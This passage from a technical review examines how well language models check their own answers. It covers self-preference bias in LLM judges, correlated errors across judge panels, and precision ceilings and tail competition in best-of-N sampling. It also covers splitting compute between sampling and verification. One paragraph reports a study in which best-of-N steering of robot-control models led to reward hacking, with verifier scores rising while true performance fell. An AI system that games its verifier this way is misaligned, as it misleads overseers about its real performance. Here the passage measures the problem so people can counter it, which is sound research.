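Self-correction requires more of a model than selection does. The model must notice that its one answer is wrong and then write a better one. In best-of-N, a correct answer may already be in the pool, and the model only has to rate it above the others. A model that fails at self-correction may therefore still be able to select correct answers. Later self-correction results were also less uniform. Revision helped Gemini 1.5 Pro with trip planning but made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse on the MATH benchmark.

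Lu and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of tasks, testing 37 open models on nine tasks. Checking helped most with competition and grade-school mathematics, Sudoku, and 3SAT, in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It helped less with general knowledge and specialised science, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' result on trivia.

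But when models checked their own answers, the gain was small on every task, and smallest for the strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors would then be ones that the model's own checks tend to miss. Comparing Qwen models before and after reasoning training also supports this explanation, because training made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

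These models gave each answer a single accept-or-reject verdict. Their results may understate what self-verification can do, because comparing answers in pairs did help a reasoning model in Singh and colleagues' tests.

Those tests are still the clearest evidence of how well models choose among their own programs. Many other results on code use test suites, so they don't measure the model's judgement.

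Checking recalled facts is also harder when the facts change. After training models on invented facts, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training text. The models began giving the new answers but still accepted the old ones. A checker in this state can't choose between an outdated answer and a current one. They suggest that this is likely to happen with real facts too, because new information seldom comes with a statement that the old version is wrong.

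Self-checking also seems weak on questions about images. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, cite work by Wu and colleagues in which majority voting beat self-verification on visual mathematics. They suggest that a model choosing among answers can't tell an answer based on the image from a confident guess based on the text. In one of their examples, the question mentions that a seed grows into a tree, but the picture shows that the right answer is "leaf". Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "seed" five times out of eight.

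Zheng and Kurban's own experiment shows why tests of a selection method should match the baseline's answer format and number of samples. They favoured answers that the model gave again when they cropped or altered the image. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, this scored 86.2%, compared with 54.4% for a majority vote. However, the extra answers from the altered images were short, while those in the vote came with written reasoning. When they instead added the same number of short answers from the original image and took a vote, accuracy was 87.6%. The apparent benefit had come from the answer format.

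### Favouring its own text or not knowing better

A model may approve its own mistakes because it favours its own text, or because it doesn't know the right answer. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), the seminal evidence for favouritism came from Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models can recognise their own outputs and tend to choose them.

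A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, which isn't bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with an independent estimate of the answer's quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judges initially seemed to favour themselves, but the effect disappeared once the study adjusted for quality and removed two judges that were poor at telling good work from bad.

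A remaining difficulty is that a model usually judges badly on exactly the questions it got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate this from favouritism by changing one answer:

1. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct answer from another model, and they record the probability it assigns to its own.
2. They replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and repeat the comparison.
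3. They subtract the second probability from the first.

If the judge is simply confused by the question, both wrong answers should do about equally well. Any excess for its own answer is evidence of real self-preference. (For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a panel of other models considered the answer inferior.)

| Judge and task | Preference for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Questions |
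|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH | 42.7% | +1.4 points | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, short programs | 25.8% | +10.3 points | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured exceeded this control. On MATH, seven of the 11 judges showed no excess. Some bias remains, particularly in the larger Qwen models. However, large models make few mistakes on these tasks, so they provide few cases. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict didn't reliably reduce the bias.

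For best-of-N, gaps in knowledge that affect both a model's answers and its judgments are a more serious problem than a bias toward its own answers. The same model writes all the candidates, so a bias that raises every score equally doesn't change which one is selected. The bias matters more when an answer must reach a fixed score to pass, as in a revision loop.

Self-preference could still affect the ranking if it is stronger for some candidates than for others. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research linking self-preference to how predictable the model finds a text. If that is the cause, a model might prefer its most typical candidates and so rank a common mistake above a rare correct answer.

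### Errors that different models share

Using a different model as the checker removes favouritism towards its own text, but the two models may still believe the same wrong answer. Iyengar examined verdicts by eight language-model judges on MATH solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the correct solutions and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong solutions won the approval of at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted each wrong solution independently with a probability of 50.7%, this would have happened only about 15% of the time. (Some of these answers may have been correct ones that the benchmark's grading failed to recognise.)

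In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three much newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a preference benchmark. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, this is

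n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The three leading models therefore count as about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain much of the correlation between the best judges' errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 3% of the pairs, each judge would score about 92% against the labels and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.59, although their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors make little difference, but they tested this on weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber any label errors. They don't claim to have identified the cause of the correlation. *Decision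 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also finds that language models share errors with another kind of automated judge, and lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason.

In experiments by Lu and colleagues, checkers from a different model family brought larger gains than self-checking. The more a checker's solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

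A strong model in this test mostly checked weaker models' answers, which may explain part of that advantage. Those answers left more room for improvement than its own and probably contained mistakes that were easier to spot. A fairer test would have a model and an equally capable second model both judge the first model's answers.

### What approval is worth to a person

A pilot also indicates how far someone should trust a model that approves its own work. The odds that an answer is correct change by a simple ratio:

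odds after approval = odds before × τ / f

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − τ) / (1 − f). The table applies this to an answer that starts with a 50% chance of being right, using rates measured in three settings.

| Checker and answers | Chance after approval | Chance after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues' hard cases | 53% | 43% |
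| Average of eight judges, MATH | 65% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the full checking prompt, MATH | 83% | 14% |

The eight judges rarely rejected correct work but often accepted wrong work, so a rejection from them is much more informative than an approval.

The chance that an answer is correct before it is checked matters just as much. On harder problems, where only 10% of answers are correct, the same approval from Gemini 1.5 Pro would raise that chance to about 36%, assuming its acceptance rates stayed the same, though they would probably get worse. At the other extreme, most of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected on MATH were correct.

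These calculations apply to an answer the model checks once, not to one selected from many candidates. If a system draws 200 candidates and submits the one with the highest score, that score will usually be high even if all 200 are wrong. A model's approval of the final answer also doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since even o1-preview accepted a fifth of the solutions that reached the right answer only by coincidence.

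A second model is worth adding if it is capable enough and tends to make different mistakes. Capability can matter more than independence. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose better among its own solutions than the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash did. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. A person can compare possible checkers by running them on the same pilot and counting how many of the wrong answers that the generator gave and accepted are caught by each one.

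## Why accuracy levels off or falls as samples are added

After a pilot measures how often a model accepts correct and wrong answers, simple algebra gives an estimate of how accurate the system can get with more candidates. If the system submits any candidate that passes verification, accuracy rises and then levels off at a fixed limit. If it submits the highest-scoring candidate, accuracy can keep rising, level off or fall.

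### The precision ceiling

Suppose that the model accepts or rejects each candidate and the system submits a random one of those that pass. If none pass, the system gives no answer, which counts as a failure. Iyengar derives the chance of success on a single problem. Let p be pass@1, τ the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. Each new candidate is then:

- correct and accepted, with probability a = τp
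- wrong and accepted, with probability f(1 − p)
- rejected otherwise

The chance that a candidate passes, rightly or wrongly, is s = a + f(1 − p).

Choosing a random accepted candidate gives the same chance of success as going through the candidates in order and submitting the first one that passes. That candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many rejections came before it. The chance that at least one of N candidates passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, so

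success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. A pilot measures this same precision. More samples make the system more likely to have something to submit, but they don't make the submission more reliable.

For example, with p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.18 and s is 0.26, so the ceiling is 69%.

| Candidates | Coverage | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | No answer |
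|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 31% | 1% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 69% | 31% | nearly 0% |

Going from 4 to 16 candidates raises the share of questions answered correctly by about 20 percentage points, but it also raises the share answered wrongly by 9 points. The increase in wrong answers matters when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

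False acceptances lower accuracy much more than false rejections do here. If the model never rejected a correct candidate, the ceiling would rise only from 69% to 71%, because after a false rejection the system just needs another sample. Halving the false acceptance rate would raise the ceiling to 82%. The loss from false acceptances also grows with the number of candidates. With two candidates, accuracy is about one point lower than it would be if the checker never accepted a wrong answer, and with 16 it is 27 points lower.

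The ceiling is much lower on hard problems. At p = 0.01, the same acceptance rates give a ceiling of 8%, and success gets close to it within about 30 candidates, when coverage is only 26%. The curve flattens before a correct candidate has had much chance to appear, because a wrong one has usually passed verification by then.

Self-verification seems prone to the more damaging error, accepting wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. As a rough illustration, if a model with that ratio rejected 2% of its correct answers, it would accept about 53% of its wrong ones. If 20% of its samples were correct (p = 0.2), its accuracy could rise no higher than 32%.

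### Why a late acceptance is less trustworthy

Across problems of different difficulty, a candidate accepted after many rejections is less likely to be correct than one accepted early, because the rejections suggest that the problem is too hard for the model. On any single problem, the number of earlier rejections doesn't change how likely an accepted candidate is to be correct.

Suppose that each candidate has a p = 0.54 chance of being correct on half the problems, and that the model can't solve the other half at all. As before, it accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of incorrect ones. If the model accepts its first candidate, that candidate is correct 77% of the time. If it rejects nine candidates and accepts the tenth, the tenth is correct only about 1% of the time, because a problem with nine rejected candidates is almost certainly one the model can't solve.

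*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, among problems that take N attempts to yield an accepted answer, the expected share of false acceptances rises with N. Human experts who re-marked accepted answers to mathematics problems found the same trend. A system that keeps sampling until an answer is accepted should therefore report how many attempts it took.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent, which is reasonable for separate samples but not for search branches that share their early steps. Iyengar also warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers could bias the predictions, especially at large N. Where the assumptions hold, accuracy rises quickly with N and then levels off, but never falls. On a whole benchmark, the rise can last longer because the model may hardly ever accept a wrong answer to some of the problems.

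Iyengar tested the formula's predictions from small pilots on the MATH and programming candidates that Brown and colleagues had published. With a simulated checker, the predictions were off by 1.9 points on average for up to 8,192 candidates. A power law fitted to the same pilots was off by 7.6 points, because it kept predicting growth. But that checker was built to follow the formula's assumptions. With real unit tests as the checker, the formula was off by 2.1 points and the power law by 2.8, a much smaller gap.

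### When repeating a check doesn't help

Checking a candidate several times and taking the majority verdict removes random error, but not the errors a model makes consistently. Iyengar gives each candidate a passing rate, q, the chance that any one check accepts it. With enough checks, the majority will almost certainly accept a candidate if q is above one half and reject it if q is below. Repetition therefore makes a correct solution that passes 60% of its checks almost certain to be accepted, but it does the same for a wrong solution that passes 75%.

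The precision ceiling depends on the acceptance rates only through the ratio f/τ. Let T_k and F_k be the true and false acceptance rates under a majority of k checks. Then k checks lower the ceiling, compared with a single check, exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Majority voting does harm if it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. A rise in false acceptances alone does not make it harmful.

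Iyengar gives two examples in which 40% of candidates are correct. Of the wrong candidates, 60% have a passing rate of 75% and the rest have a passing rate of 5%. The examples differ only in their correct candidates. The last column of the table applies a stricter rule, under which a single failed check rejects a candidate. This rule worked well on olympiad proofs.

| Correct candidates | Ceiling with one check | With a majority of many checks | With five checks that must all pass |
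|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | 56% | 50% | 81% |
| All pass 60% of their checks | 46% | 53% | 27% |

The strict rule works well only if correct candidates pass nearly every check. A pilot that records several verdicts per candidate can show whether they do.

Iyengar then tested the condition on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, assigning each check at random to one of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, taking nine checks instead of one multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026, so the condition holds narrowly. If half the candidates were correct, the ceiling would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%. The measured success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra checks didn't help. Many of the wrong answers are accepted by most of the judges, and a majority vote can't correct that.

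On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, nine checks cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grows with the number of candidates because a higher ceiling on success matters most once the system nearly always has an answer to submit.

These checks came from different models. A single model that checks repeatedly probably repeats its mistakes even more often, so the MATH-500 result may overstate how well self-verification works.

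Larger panels of judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five judges accounted for 90% of that. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be disputes about the labels, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which human annotators disagreed.

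A user in this situation sees verdicts become more consistent while accuracy stays the same.

### Why the highest score can be wrong

A majority verdict also discards information that an average score keeps. On the AIME problem where only one of Zhao and colleagues' 200 candidates was correct, up to 25 wrong candidates could pass a majority rule, but ranking by average score still picks the correct one.

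Ranking has a different limit from the precision ceiling. As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and Iyengar proves that accuracy approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest scores. With a coarse scale, this share can be no better than the accuracy of choosing at random. On the programming problem where nine of the 12 candidates with full marks were wrong, best-of-N accuracy would settle at 25% if those proportions held, the same as choosing at random among all 16 candidates.

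The two limits are related. If a checker gives scores, each pass mark has its own true and false acceptance rates. The plot of one rate against the other across all pass marks is the ROC curve. Choosing the top score among very many candidates is like setting the pass mark as high as it will go. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that this curve and the generator's coverage together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

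The top scores can include more wrong candidates than the average scores would suggest. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. In their main example, both groups have normally distributed (bell-shaped) scores. Correct candidates have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong ones have mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n scores from a normal distribution is roughly

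μ + σ√(2 ln n)

For small n, the mean matters most. As n grows, the second term takes over, and the group whose scores are more spread out eventually produces the highest one. This gives four patterns:

| Higher average score | More spread-out scores | Accuracy as candidates are added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises throughout |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises |
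| Wrong | Wrong | Falls throughout |

(If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins in the long run.)

A made-up example shows how much the spread of scores matters. One candidate in five is correct, and correct candidates score one point higher on average than wrong ones. In one case, the wrong candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the correct candidates' scores 0.6. In the other, the two standard deviations are swapped.

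| Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy if wrong scores are more spread out | Accuracy if correct scores are more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 44% |
| 8 | 83% | 42% | 62% |
| 16 | 97% | 41% | 79% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 33% | 98% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 20% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | nearly 100% |

In both cases, a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one 80% of the time, so the two checkers have the same AUROC. If a pilot reports only AUROC, readers can't tell whether a checker can safely choose among 1,000 candidates or would do worse than a single attempt.

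Even in the favourable case, extra samples help much less with an imperfect checker than with a perfect one. With 64 candidates, the chance that none is correct is less than one in a million, but the system still submits a wrong one 2% of the time. Yano and colleagues show that, with normally distributed scores, errors fall roughly as a power of n, whereas with perfect selection they fall exponentially. Accuracy can therefore rise so slowly that it looks like a plateau on a graph.

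### The crossover point

When correct candidates have the higher average but wrong ones have the larger spread, the two highest scores are expected to meet where

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

In the example, where the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. Accuracy peaks a little earlier, at around 8 to 16 candidates, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones four to one and so have more chances at a high score, which the formula doesn't account for. Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale for the turning point, not the exact optimum.

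The crossover point n* is extremely sensitive to the gap between the standard deviations. If the gap were 0.3 instead of 0.4, n* would be about 260. If it were 0.2, n* would be about 270,000, and few users would ever draw enough samples to see a decline.

To see which pattern occurs in practice, Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 candidates for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. They used six reward models, so this is not a test of self-verification. They summarized the results for 18 combinations of reward model, benchmark and generator. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger spread of scores in 16. In those 16, accuracy should rise and then fall as samples are added.

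Yet for the four reward models with fully tabulated results, overall accuracy kept rising from 32 candidates to 8,192. One explanation is that reaching the crossover often takes too many candidates. Using the average figures for each combination, the formula puts the crossover at about 20 candidates for the reward model RAMO on GSM8K, but at thousands for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on MATH.

The normal distribution may also describe these scores poorly. Best-of-N depends only on the highest scores, while a standard deviation reflects the whole range. On GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail at the low end with all six reward models, so part of their larger spread came from obviously bad answers, which best-of-N never selects. In a separate test on MATH candidates from Pythia-12B, a normal distribution fitted RAMO's scores for wrong answers acceptably on only about 5% of problems.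 The formula for n* assumes normal scores, although the idea of competing tails applies without that assumption.

Performance falls on some tasks as samples are added, and an overall average can hide this. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that control robots, using verifiers with deliberate errors. In one group of tasks, chosen because it showed this decline, the share completed safely fell from 82% with 30 candidate actions to 70% with 75. Across all 60 cases, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier.

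In another task, placing a frying pan, the verifier's average score for the robot's chosen action rose from 0.12 to 0.20 as candidates were added, while the action's true score fell slightly below zero. A user without the right answers would see only the verifier's score rising. That rise is no evidence that accuracy is improving, because the best score in a growing pool can only rise or stay the same.

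### Stopping without knowing the answers

Yano and colleagues turn the crossover into a stopping rule that needs no labelled answers:

1. The system draws and scores at least 32 candidates, because the approximation is unreliable for fewer.
2. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct candidates.
3. If the lower group has the larger spread, it calculates n*.
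4. If it has already drawn n* candidates or more, it stops and submits the highest scorer. Otherwise, it draws more and repeats the calculation until the budget runs out.

The table compares the rule with drawing all 8,192 candidates. The "declining problems" are those on which Yano and colleagues found that more samples eventually reduced accuracy.

| Reward model | All problems: no stopping | All problems: stopping rule | Declining problems: no stopping | Declining problems: stopping rule | Samples saved |
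|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves between a fifth and a third of the samples and barely lowers overall accuracy. But it recovers only part of the loss on problems where accuracy falls as samples are added, because it often stops too late or not at all. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on those problems was 15.8% at 32 candidates, twice what the rule achieved with the full budget.

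It did better than an earlier stopping rule at large budgets. At an average of 1,024 candidates per problem, it reached 33.9% accuracy, while four versions of the earlier rule reached between 31.5% and 32.2%. At 32 candidates, they performed almost the same.

One risk is that the higher-scoring group may be the wrong answers, as it was in 11% of the problem instances. In most of those, the wrong answers also had the larger spread, so the rule would not stop sampling and would do no additional harm. Stopping could prevent a later recovery in only 1.4% of instances, where the correct answers had the lower average and the larger spread. These figures come from the known labels, which the fitted groups may not match. The procedure finds two groups even if every candidate is wrong.

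A normal distribution is an especially doubtful choice for self-verification scores near the top of their range, because an average of 50 yes-or-no verdicts can't exceed 1 and can take only 51 values. With so few possible values, accuracy may settle between 0% and 100% instead of approaching either, at the share of correct candidates among those with the best possible score.

### Why more samples helped Gemini

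Competition between the highest-scoring correct and wrong solutions can also explain the implicit scaling that Zhao and colleagues observed with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The top correct solutions scored higher than the top wrong ones, so a correct solution was more likely to be selected from a larger pool.

A small change to the wrong candidates can reverse this. In the earlier made-up example of implicit scaling, the 2% of candidates that are both correct and clearly written score 0.95, and the wrong ones score 0.70. Now suppose one candidate in 200 is a polished wrong answer that scores 0.99 instead of 0.70. The table shows the chance of submitting a correct answer.

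| Candidates | Without polished mistakes | With one polished mistake per 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 80 | 80% | 54% |
| 200 | 98% | 36% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1% |

With ten candidates, the two cases look almost the same. Accuracy then rises in both until convincing wrong answers are common enough among the candidates that the model usually selects one.

The number of checks per candidate also matters, because a wrong answer with few checks can score high by chance. This may be why Zhao and colleagues saw the largest gains when they increased candidates and checks together. More checks don't filter out a wrong answer that looks convincing, because the model marks it correct nearly every time.

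The experiment stopped at 200 candidates, so accuracy could still fall with more. A small pilot might also miss such a decline. In the example with polished mistakes, a pilot with 64 candidates for the problem would contain no polished mistakes 73% of the time, and drawing more candidates would then appear safe.

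## Dividing a compute budget between sampling and checking

Most comparisons between self-verification and majority voting give both methods the same number of candidates, which leaves out the compute used for checking. To divide a budget between sampling and checking, one also needs to know whether using that compute to sample more candidates for a majority vote would improve accuracy more.

### What a check costs in votes

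Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared checking and voting at equal compute. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If the same model solves and checks, the cost therefore depends only on how much it writes. Suppose that it writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and that a check is λ times as long as a solution. The total cost, measured in solutions, is

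C = S(1 + λV)

A majority vote among S solutions involves no checks, so it uses S units of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to generate one solution. If each check takes two units (λ = 2), generating four solutions and checking each one 32 times takes 4 × (1 + 64) = 260 units, the same as a majority vote among 260 solutions.

Ignoring the compute used for checking can make it look far more efficient than it is. In one test, checking with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained for the task matched the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many solutions, but each solution was checked 32 times. Replacing 16 votes with four checked solutions would therefore take 16 times as much compute.

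Within the same budget, the model can also sample a few solutions and check each one many times, or do the reverse. The table shows some ways to divide 260 units with λ = 2 on a hard problem that the model solves in 5% of its attempts.

| Checks per solution | Solutions | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 20 | 64% |
| 2 | 52 | 93% |
| 0 | 260 | nearly 100% |

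Checking each solution 32 times leaves little random error in the scores, but the sampled solutions usually don't include a correct one. With no checks, the samples almost certainly include a correct solution, but it will lose the vote if any wrong answer is more common. The best split depends on how reliable a single check is.

The formula counts only the tokens the model writes, so it leaves out the compute used to read the problem and solution for each check. Singhi and colleagues also based λ on the maximum lengths they allowed, such as 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution, so the true ratio may differ. The formula doesn't include waiting time either, which checking adds because a check can't start until its solution is finished, whereas the solutions for a vote can all be generated at once.

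### Results at equal compute

Singhi and colleagues scored each solution by the average probability the model gave to "Yes" at the end of its checks, and submitted the highest-scoring one. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and QwQ-32B checked their own solutions with only a prompt, which is self-verification in the strict sense. Singhi and colleagues trained the two smaller models on checks that GPT-4o wrote of their solutions to MATH training problems. GPT-4o was given the reference solutions, and the training used only the checks that reached the right verdict.

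The table shows how much compute checking needed, as a multiple of what voting used to reach its best accuracy.

| Model | Benchmark | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained checker | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained checker | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained checker | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
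| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt only | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt only | GPQA | not reported | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompt only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Voting worked better at low compute budgets in every case. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, its accuracy levelled off at about 128 solutions. Generating 128 times as many, or about 16,000, would take about as much compute as the largest setting in the experiment, 256 solutions with 32 checks each.

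However, once voting has levelled off, no number of extra votes would produce the additional 3.8%, so a check isn't necessarily worth 128 times less than a vote. The remaining options are to use compute for checks, switch to a better model, or accept the accuracy already reached.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. If the reported figures are percentage points, 3.8% is about five of the 128 MATH problems tested, and 2.5% is less than two of the 64 GPQA questions and less than one of the 30 AIME questions. The near doubling on AIME 2024 probably starts from a very low score. In *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a vote among 64 answers from the same Llama model solved only two of the 30 questions.

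QwQ-32B is the only model in the table trained to reason at length, so its results are the most relevant to current systems. It needed the smallest multiples, but 30 questions are too few to show that reasoning models generally get more from their checks.

Checking helped most on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, the trained Llama checker improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 40% into 52%. This would make sense if correct answers to hard problems are often too rare to win a vote.

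The quality of the checks also mattered, since the trained Llama checker reached the same accuracy as the untrained one with up to 16 times less compute. Checking usually did well only with at least 32 checks per solution, which Singhi and colleagues take as a sign that individual checks are noisy. If models get better at checking, they should need fewer checks, and the multiples in the table should fall.

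### How the split changes with the budget

To find the best split, Singhi and colleagues tried up to 128 solutions with up to 128 checks each, using the trained Llama checker on MATH. They found the most accurate combination at each budget and fitted a curve to the results:

best S ∝ C^0.57

best V ∝ C^0.39

Ten times the budget should therefore go towards about 3.7 times as many solutions (10^0.57) and 2.5 times as many checks on each (10^0.39). Starting from 16 solutions with 8 checks each, that would mean about 59 solutions with 20 checks each.

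The exponents vary by model, but the number of solutions grew faster than the number of checks per solution in each case. For a tenfold budget, the fit for Qwen-2.5-7B gives 5.6 times as many solutions and 2.1 times as many checks per solution. For Llama-3.3-70B, it gives 4.9 times as many solutions and 2.7 times as many checks per solution. The Llama fit therefore implies about 13 times as many checks in total, which would exceed the tenfold budget if checks used most of the compute, so the fit can hold only over a limited range.

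These curves show the best way to divide a compute budget between generating solutions and checking them, assuming the system checks at all. Over much of the budget range, a plain vote among the solutions would have been more accurate for the same compute.

### What 10,000 checks cost

Zhao and colleagues used a very large checking budget in their full procedure on the AIME. With 200 candidates per question, 50 checks per candidate and about 13,000 tokens per check, the model generates about 130 million tokens per question for the checks alone. At the public price of Gemini 1.5 Pro at the time, about $5 per million output tokens, the checks cost about $650 per question.

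The checks for all 15 questions would cost nearly $10,000. The complete procedure answered four more questions correctly than a vote among the same candidates, so each additional correct answer would cost about $2,400.

No candidate could be longer than 8,192 tokens, so the same number of tokens would have been enough to generate at least 16,000 more candidates. But these would not have helped voting, because a vote among 10,000 candidates was no more accurate on the AIME than a vote among 50. A stronger model would have been a better use of the money. According to its published score, OpenAI's o1-preview came within one question of the full procedure with a single attempt, which must have cost a tiny fraction of $650.

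Zhao and colleagues estimate that their preliminary round of checks would lower the cost to about $200 per question, and that using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker would cut it to about $12. They estimate that this version would use about as much total compute as a vote among 500 candidates.

The cheaper checker kept some of the benefit, as the table shows. All three columns use 200 candidates from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

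| Benchmark | Majority vote | Flash as checker | Pro as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15 questions) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 460 | 456 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 119 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 84 | 97 |

On LiveBench Reasoning, checking with Pro gained 22 correct answers over voting, while checking with Flash gained 9. On LiveBench Math, Pro gained 17 and Flash gained 1, and on MATH, Flash did worse than voting. A cheaper checker is therefore worth trying first, but its results on one kind of task don't show how well it will do on another.

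### Why fixed rules fail

Iyengar tested whether a simple rule could decide how to spend a budget on many different tasks. His alternative, SPLIT, predicts the accuracy of each possible plan from measurements on a labelled pilot, using the success formula behind the precision ceiling. It then chooses the plan with the highest predicted accuracy that fits the budget.

He used half the problems in each benchmark as the pilot, usually with 32 candidates per problem, and tested the chosen plan on the other half. He measured regret, which is how many percentage points a plan falls short of the best plan in hindsight. The table shows the average regret from choosing how many verdicts to get on each candidate. The candidates and the eight judges are the same as in his test of repeated checks, so this isn't self-verification.

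| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| More solutions and more checks, solutions growing faster | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one check per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

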